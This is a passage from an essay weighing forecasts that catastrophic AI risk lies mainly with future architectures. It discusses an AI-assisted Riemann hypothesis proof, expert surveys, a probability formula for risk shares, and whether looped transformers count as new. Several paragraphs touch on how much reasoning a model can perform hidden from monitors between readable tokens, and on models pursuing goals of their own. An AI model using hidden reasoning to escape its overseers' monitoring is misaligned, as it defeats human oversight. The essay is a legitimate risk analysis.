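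Almost everyone underestimated this progress, not just the sceptics. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of January predictions, found that by early March a prediction about the length of software tasks AI could complete already looked too conservative.

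The superforecasters gave the event a 10% chance. A single surprise does not discredit that forecast, since one in ten such events should happen, but it counts more heavily against anyone who was more certain the event wouldn't happen. A 1% forecast gave it a tenth of the superforecasters' probability, while a 50% forecast gave it five times as much.

### Did the forecast fail?

Ruthenis could argue that it did not. He ruled out discoveries in which language models "autonomously invent whole new fields or revolutionize technology", and Claude did not work alone on the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

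Nobody understands the proof yet, so nobody can tell whether it contains a new field of mathematics. Tao said in March that a solution would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof's 17 million lines contain one or the other. People may also have been able to solve the problem without AI. Mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without it.

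OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence of autonomy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and solved or made progress on about 9% of them. People still chose the problems, but did little of the mathematics. One forecaster who had predicted that AI would make no important scientific breakthroughs has said that AI should get no credit unless it does everything itself. Anyone may set that standard in advance, but a forecast that depends on it could count as correct even if AI did nearly all the work.

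A defender could also argue that the models behind these proofs may be looped transformers rather than ordinary ones. Neither company has published the models' designs. *Architecture Verified, Mythology Intact*, written before Anthropic released Claude Mythos, describes an outsider's attempt to reconstruct that model as a looped transformer, but the reconstruction was a guess based on public research. GPT-6 Astra probably loops, but Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, attributes its performance mainly to better training methods and data.

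Ruthenis's best defence is that he was describing models trained as they were in 2023. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, and his forecast might still hold for models without it. But if so, a change in training removed the limit he had in mind, which counts against the idea that this required a new architecture.

On an ordinary reading, the forecast failed, because a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics is a stellar discovery even with a person guiding the work. The narrower prediction, that language models will not invent whole fields by themselves, is still unresolved.

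The results also undermine an example in *Foom & Doom 1*. Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, to show that an idea can go undiscovered for a long time even when the problem is famous and carries a large prize, and may still turn out to be simple, as he expects the brain's learning algorithm to be. A short proof may still be found, but the first one to pass these checks was enormous, and a language model helped to find it, so a long route to a solution can sometimes work.

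None of this tests whether a model would pursue goals of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the proof was a clear warning and compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Williams thinks it is equally possible that the ability does not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

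### Surveys and a wager

For the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

This gives Ruthenis and Byrnes some support, but less than it appears to, because the missing ingredient could be a training method or a form of memory instead of an architecture, and developers do much more than scale up what they have. Expert opinion has also been unstable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism in 2025, followed by a sudden shift in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. A survey taken before that shift is a poor guide to what experts think now, and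 the shift is a reason not to rely too heavily on either the earlier scepticism or the later predictions.

The machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a more precise forecast when they bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would. With less than four weeks to go, he looks almost certain to win, because the leading models are surely still transformer-like, even if they loop some of their layers.

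A win for Frankle would show that transformers are hard to displace, as Quintin Pope argued, but not that they will never be displaced. Byrnes tentatively guesses that the next kind of AI will arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.

### Putting numbers on the claim

To say that catastrophic risk lies mainly with future architectures is to make a claim about proportions, and it depends on three probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance of a catastrophe before a new architecture takes over. Let $s$ be the chance that one does take over, if there has been no catastrophe by then, and $q$ the chance of a catastrophe after that. The chance that the world gets through the first period, changes architecture and then suffers a catastrophe is $(1-p)sq$. The future share of the total risk is therefore

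$$\frac{(1-p)\,s\,q}{p + (1-p)\,s\,q}.$$

The values below are invented. The top row roughly represents someone who shares Ruthenis's outlook, and the bottom row represents a sceptic. Each row in between is the top row with one value changed to the sceptic's.

| $p$ | $s$ | $q$ | Total risk | Future share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 46% | 96% |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 51% | 80% |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 17% | 88% |
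| 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 15% | 87% |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 14% | 29% |

Changing any one value leaves the future share at 80% or more, and changing any two leaves it above half. Changing all three lowers it to 29%. With these numbers, someone could reject much of Ruthenis's argument and still agree that most of the risk lies with future architectures.

Current architectures can be dangerous even when the future share is large. If $p$ is 0.1 and both $s$ and $q$ are 0.9, the future share is 88%, but the architectures in use now still have a one in ten chance of causing catastrophe. People deciding how carefully to handle today's models need to know $p$, which they can't work out from the share alone. Turner's estimate of 5% to 15% is not quite an estimate of $p$, because the current course might include a change of architecture, but it shows that an informed person could put $p$ well above 0.02.

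The formula also leaves a lot out. It treats catastrophe as a single yes-or-no event and assumes one clean switch from old designs to new ones, although the two would probably run side by side for years. It takes $p$ and $s$ as separate inputs, but the longer a new architecture takes to arrive, the longer the old one has to cause a disaster. It accounts for when a catastrophe happens but not why. Later systems might be more dangerous because they are more capable or because people have given them more power, in which case $q$ would be high even if the architecture made no difference.

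### Would a looped transformer count as new?

The calculation depends on when the new architecture takes over, and people already disagree about whether that has happened. Raschka calls the looped transformer "an architectural tweak" and traces the idea to a 2018 paper on Universal Transformers. *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 新浪网, treats the same technique as a contest over the most basic level of AI design. It reports that the Chinese company Zhipu adopted the technique in GLM-5.4, released on 23 November. In Kahn's article on Astra, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

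Arguments about search also conflict over which architectures count as new. Fiora Sunshine's argument depends on each layer having its own weights, so it doesn't cover a network that runs the same layers even twice, and such a network counts as new. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem covers any network that always runs a fixed number of rounds, so by that test the same network isn't new. People who monitor written reasoning care about how much computation can happen between readable tokens, and by that measure a network with two loops is much closer to a transformer than one with a thousand is.

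Whether looped transformers count as a new architecture can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% while ordinary transformers lead, 10% while looped ones do, and 10% under some later design, each assuming that the world has survived the stage before. The total is about 21%. Future architectures account for 90% of that total if looped transformers count as new, but only 43% if they don't.

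After a disaster involving a looped model, both Ruthenis and his critics could claim to have been right. Ruthenis had warned about a small modification that developers would dismiss as a tweak. His critics could answer that the system was still a language model made of transformer layers, a kind of system he had called safe at any size. His forecast cannot be proven wrong if every dangerous system counts as a new architecture because it is dangerous.

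Forecasters can avoid this by naming the property that matters in advance. For example, they could define an architecture as new if it allows more than ten times GPT-4's serial depth between readable tokens. Astra would not qualify, because OpenAI says its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A catastrophe caused by Astra would therefore count against the forecast, even if the model does loop.
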